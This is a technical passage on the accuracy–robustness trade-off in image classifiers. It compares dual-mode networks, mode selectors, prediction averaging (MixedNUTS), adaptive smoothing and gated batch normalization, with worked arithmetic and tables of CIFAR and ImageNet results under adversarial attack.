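Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with dual batch normalization makes a good example. At 8/255, its clean mode has 94.91% clean accuracy and 0.10% under AutoAttack, and its robust mode has 82.77% and 46.19%. Suppose that a selector sends a share $a$ of clean images to the robust mode and a share $b$ of attacked images to the clean mode. If its mistakes are unrelated to how hard the images are, the whole system has

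$$\text{clean accuracy}=(1-a)\times 94.91\%+a\times 82.77\%,$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=(1-b)\times 46.19\%+b\times 0.10\%.$$

With 10% of clean images in the wrong mode, clean accuracy is 93.7%, only slightly below the clean mode's accuracy. With 30% of attacked images in the wrong mode, robust accuracy is 32.4%. A mistake on an attacked image lowers accuracy nearly four times as much as a mistake on a clean one.

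The second formula assumes that the attacker aims each perturbation at the mode that will process it. It also treats $b$ as fixed, which is a more serious simplification because an attacker who knows the selector can search for perturbations that make it choose the wrong mode.

An image is safe only if no perturbation within the budget fools the mode that the selector chooses for the perturbed image. For 99.9% of images, some perturbation fools the clean mode, so protection against attacks on that mode depends almost entirely on the selector. The attacker also has an advantage because the search starts from an unmodified image, which a good selector already sends to the clean mode, as happens for 90% of images in the example. If the attacker can fool the clean mode on all of these without changing the selector's choice, robust accuracy drops to about 4.7%. If the attacker can also redirect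 the other 10% to the clean mode and fool it there, robust accuracy drops to 0.1%.

Adversarial training is not an obvious way to protect the mode selector from attack. It trains a classifier to give the same answer for an image and every perturbed copy within the attack budget, but a selector has to choose the clean mode for the original and the robust mode for any copy that would fool the clean mode.

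*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) proves that a perfect selector between a standard and a robust classifier exists, provided that no perturbed image lies within the perturbation budget of two images with different labels. The proof defines the selector as choosing the standard classifier whenever that classifier is right. Building such a selector would require knowing the correct label, so the proof does not show that one can be built in practice.

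### Reading pairs of accuracies

Papers on two-mode networks often report the clean mode's clean accuracy next to the robust mode's robust accuracy, and readers can easily mistake the pair for the performance of one classifier. The table shows the difference for Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer with two classification tokens, trained on ImageNet with equal loss weights. The first and last rows combine the better figures from two classifiers.

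| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens with a perfect selector | 83.56% | 49.87% |
| Clean mode alone | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Robust mode alone | 77.69% | 49.87% |
| Standard training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Two separate networks with a perfect selector | 82.64% | 56.19% |

If every image may be under attack, the user has to run the robust mode, which has 0.8 points more clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and six points less robust accuracy. The pair in the first row gains almost seven points of clean accuracy for the same loss, but only if a perfect selector chooses the mode for each image. Such a selector would also work with two separate networks. Compared with them, the shared network would be 0.9 points more accurate on clean images and 6.3 points less robust, and its main advantage would be that it takes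 half the storage.

For AR-AT, Waseda and colleagues report the deployed network's accuracy, which is 87.93% on clean inputs and 52.13% under PGD-20. They could have reported 92.84% clean accuracy with the same robust accuracy by using the discarded clean layers for clean inputs and the adversarial layers for attacked ones. They also point out that earlier networks with two sets of normalization layers need "test-time oracle selection" to get the best clean and robust accuracy together.

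The right comparison therefore depends on how the network will be used.

| Way of deploying the network | Figures to report | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An operator sets the mode | Both accuracies of each mode | A standard and a robust network with the same switch |
| One fixed blend | Both accuracies of that blend | Any single classifier of the same size |
| Average of both modes' predictions | Both accuracies, with the attack aimed at the average | An average of two separate networks, at the same compute |
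| Learned selector | Both accuracies, with the attack aimed at the selector and both modes together | The robust mode alone, and a fixed average |
| Second branch discarded | Both accuracies of the remaining network | Any single classifier of the same size |

### Setting the mode by context

An operator who knows where an image came from can choose the mode on that basis. A hospital could use the clean mode for images straight from its own scanner and the robust mode for files that strangers upload. An attacker can't affect this choice by changing the pixels, but the clean mode has no defense against someone who gains access to the scanner's files.

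If half of the clean images come from the trusted source, Zhang and colleagues' network would have an average clean accuracy of 88.8% and keep its full 46.19% robust accuracy on uploads. But honest people who upload images would get the less accurate mode.

Without information about the source, the operator has to pick one mode for everything. If $q$ is the share of images under attack, the robust mode classifies more images correctly overall when

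$$46.09\,q>12.14\,(1-q),$$

which means when attackers have altered more than about 21% of the images. Few services are likely to face that many attacks. But an operator might still prefer the robust mode, because an error that an attacker chose can do more harm than a random one.

### Blending instead of choosing

A fixed adversarial model soup has no separate modes, so an attacker cannot influence which one is used. Rebuffi and colleagues give the lack of a choice as one reason for making soups, since the user of a two-mode network has to know which mode each image needs. A soup is a single classifier, so its clean and adversarial accuracies can be compared directly with those of other classifiers. But the trade-off between them is the same for every image.

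Averaging the two modes' predictions, as in Rebuffi and colleagues' ensembles, also avoids the choice. Bai and colleagues explain why this kind of average can work, using two separately trained networks. With weight $w$ on the robust network, the average is

$$p(x)=(1-w)\,p_{\mathrm{std}}(x)+w\,p_{\mathrm{rob}}(x),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{rob}}$ are the class probabilities from the standard and the robust network. In the worst case, the attacked standard network gives a wrong class a probability of 1. The average is still right if the robust network puts the correct class ahead of every other class by a margin $m$ that satisfies

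$$w\,m\ge 1-w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

At $w=0.5$ the robust network would have to be completely certain, and at any lower $w$ no margin is large enough. A margin of 0.67 is enough at $w=0.6$, and a margin of 0.25 is enough at $w=0.8$.

The average also improves clean accuracy because robust networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the two most probable classes for a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust network's mean gap was 0.774 on images it classified correctly under AutoAttack but only 0.434 on clean images it misclassified. The standard network's mean gap was 0.982 on clean images it classified correctly and 0.986 on attacked images it misclassified.

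Take $w=0.6$ and suppose the two networks disagree about the same two classes. On a clean image, the standard network's correct vote counts for 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.39 and the robust network's wrong vote for 0.6 × 0.434 = 0.26, so the average is right. On an attacked image, the robust network's correct vote counts for 0.46 and the standard network's wrong vote for 0.39, so the average is right again. But the gap in confidence varies from image to image, and the attacker now only has to make the robust network less certain, not change its answer. When Bai and colleagues attacked the average itself with PGD-20, accuracy rose quickly around $w=0.5$, from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's own accuracy.

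*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) increases the difference in confidence. It counts the standard network's prediction as a full vote for its top class. This does little harm under attack, when that network is already almost certain of its wrong answer. It then transforms the robust network's scores so that confident predictions become more confident and doubtful ones become less confident. A search over 512 combinations sets the transformation's three parameters without any training.

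On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best robust model without mixing and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. A full vote has no useful gradient, so ordinary attacks could fail even if the model isn't robust. Bai and colleagues therefore designed attacks that get around this problem and used them along with AutoAttack. The evaluation is careful, though the people who ran it also developed the method.

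MixedNUTS has to store and run two complete networks. A two-mode network would save most of the storage, but its modes share nearly all their weights, so a perturbation that fools one might more often fool the other. Its robust mode would also need to have low confidence in its wrong predictions. Rebuffi and colleagues' good results from averaging two modes are encouraging, but they don't resolve either issue.

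### Letting a network decide

A detector of adversarial images, which seems like the natural selector, can itself be attacked. As Bai and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner (2017) treated a classifier and its detector as one network and attacked both at once, which brought the detection rate close to zero. A selector's accuracy on ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence of its security, which has to be tested with attacks that target the selector and the classifier together.

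#### A gate in every normalization layer

In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020; not the TWINS or DeCIR groups) put four branches in each normalization layer, one for clean images and three for attacks that use different measures of perturbation size. During training, each kind of image goes through its own branch. At test time, a small gate in each layer estimates the kind of image and weights the four branches' outputs accordingly.

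They also added a two-way gate to Xie and Yuille's dual batch normalization, which directly tests automatic selection. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-20. The third column covers attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.03, just under 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack of all three kinds.

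| Network | Clean accuracy | Limit on each pixel value | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel value | 84.2% | 42.1% | 17.8% |
| Dual batch normalization with a gate | 79.4% | 40.1% | 20.7% |
| Four gated branches | 80.7% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

With a gate to choose the branch, dual batch normalization was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean images and slightly less accurate under the attacks used in adversarial training. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gated network trained on all three kinds of attack and had to handle them in one branch. Still, it kept almost none of the high clean accuracy that makes a clean mode attractive.

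The network with four branches is much more robust, but its clean accuracy is nine points below that of standard training. Liu and colleagues tried two attacks designed for their method. One generates perturbations to fool the gates, and the other lets the attacker pick the branch by hand. They report about the same robustness as before and suggest that an attacker can't easily fool the gates in every layer at once, because each gate uses different features.

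Neither attack, as described, aims both to fool the gates and to cause a classification error. The ordinary attacks, which include AutoAttack and several gradient-free methods, do target the complete classifier, so the results have some basis. But an attack with both goals would be a more convincing test.

#### A mixing network

Adaptive smoothing, the main method in Bai and colleagues' 2023 paper, replaces the fixed weight $w$ with one that depends on the image. A mixing network based on ResNet-18 computes this weight from intermediate features of two frozen classifiers, one standard and one robust. The network trains on clean and attacked images.

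The mixing network needs to do more than detect attacks, because which classifier does better depends on which one the attacker targeted. A perturbation designed for the robust classifier often doesn't affect the standard one. Bai and colleagues attacked averages of the two classifiers with different fixed weights on the robust one. The robust classifier did better on the resulting images up to a weight of 0.9967, and the standard one did better above that.

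They tested the system against increasingly well-informed attackers. In the table, the first PGD-20 attack uses the gradients of the two classifiers but not of the mixing network, and the second uses all of them. The last column shows results for a version of AutoAttack that uses all the gradients and adds a component designed to shift the weight to the standard classifier.

| Dataset | Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, partial gradients | PGD-20, all gradients | Adaptive AutoAttack |
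|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, partial gradients | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, all gradients | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack's improved PGD | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, partial gradients | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, all gradients | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack's improved PGD | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.80% |

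An attacker who influences the selector can do more damage. In the first CIFAR-100 row, access to the mixing network's gradient alone lowered accuracy from 40.04% to 30.59%. Training against stronger attacks recovered much of the loss but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

Whether the mixing network's gain in clean accuracy justifies its loss in robust accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier alone had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best-trained mixing network gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 10.4 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the robust classifier alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack, and the mixing network gained 11.7 points and lost 4.2.

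Applying the formulas for a hard switch makes these results comparable to the earlier example. On CIFAR-10, where the standard classifier has 95.28% clean accuracy, the system performs as if it sent 36% of clean images to the robust classifier and 20% of attacked images to the standard one. On CIFAR-100, the shares are 47% and 11%. The mixing network kept robust accuracy well above the worst case of zero, but partly by giving up a lot of the available clean accuracy.

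With stronger base classifiers, the system reached 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for its robust classifier alone. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% and 38.72%, gaining about ten points in clean accuracy and losing about four under attack. Each pair of figures describes one complete system under attack, so it doesn't combine results from two modes.

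It is still unclear whether the attacks were strong enough to test the mixing network. Adding a component aimed at that network changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points compared with ordinary AutoAttack on the whole system, either because AutoAttack was already exploiting the network as well as it could or because the added component was weak. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that a detector can fail against kinds of attack missing from its training.

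The later MixedNUTS uses no mixing network, to avoid adding another neural network that attackers might exploit. On CIFAR-100, it gained almost eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robustness. A learned selector therefore has to outperform a well-tuned fixed average, not just the robust classifier alone, to justify the extra training and risk.

### Keeping only one branch

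AR-AT avoids the selection problem by discarding its clean layers, which lowers clean accuracy by 4.91 points. A selector that sent every clean image to the clean layers could recover all of that, but robust accuracy would fall by half a point for each 1% of attacked images it also sent there. If clean and robust accuracy count equally, misdirecting 10% of attacked images would cancel the gain.

If a selector for AR-AT made mistakes at the same rates as adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy would rise from 87.93% to about 91.1% and robust accuracy would fall from 52.13% to about 42.3%. This estimate is rough because it applies rates measured under AutoAttack to accuracies measured under PGD-20. But it suggests that when the robust mode is already fairly accurate on clean images, discarding the other branch is better than relying on a selector to choose between the two.
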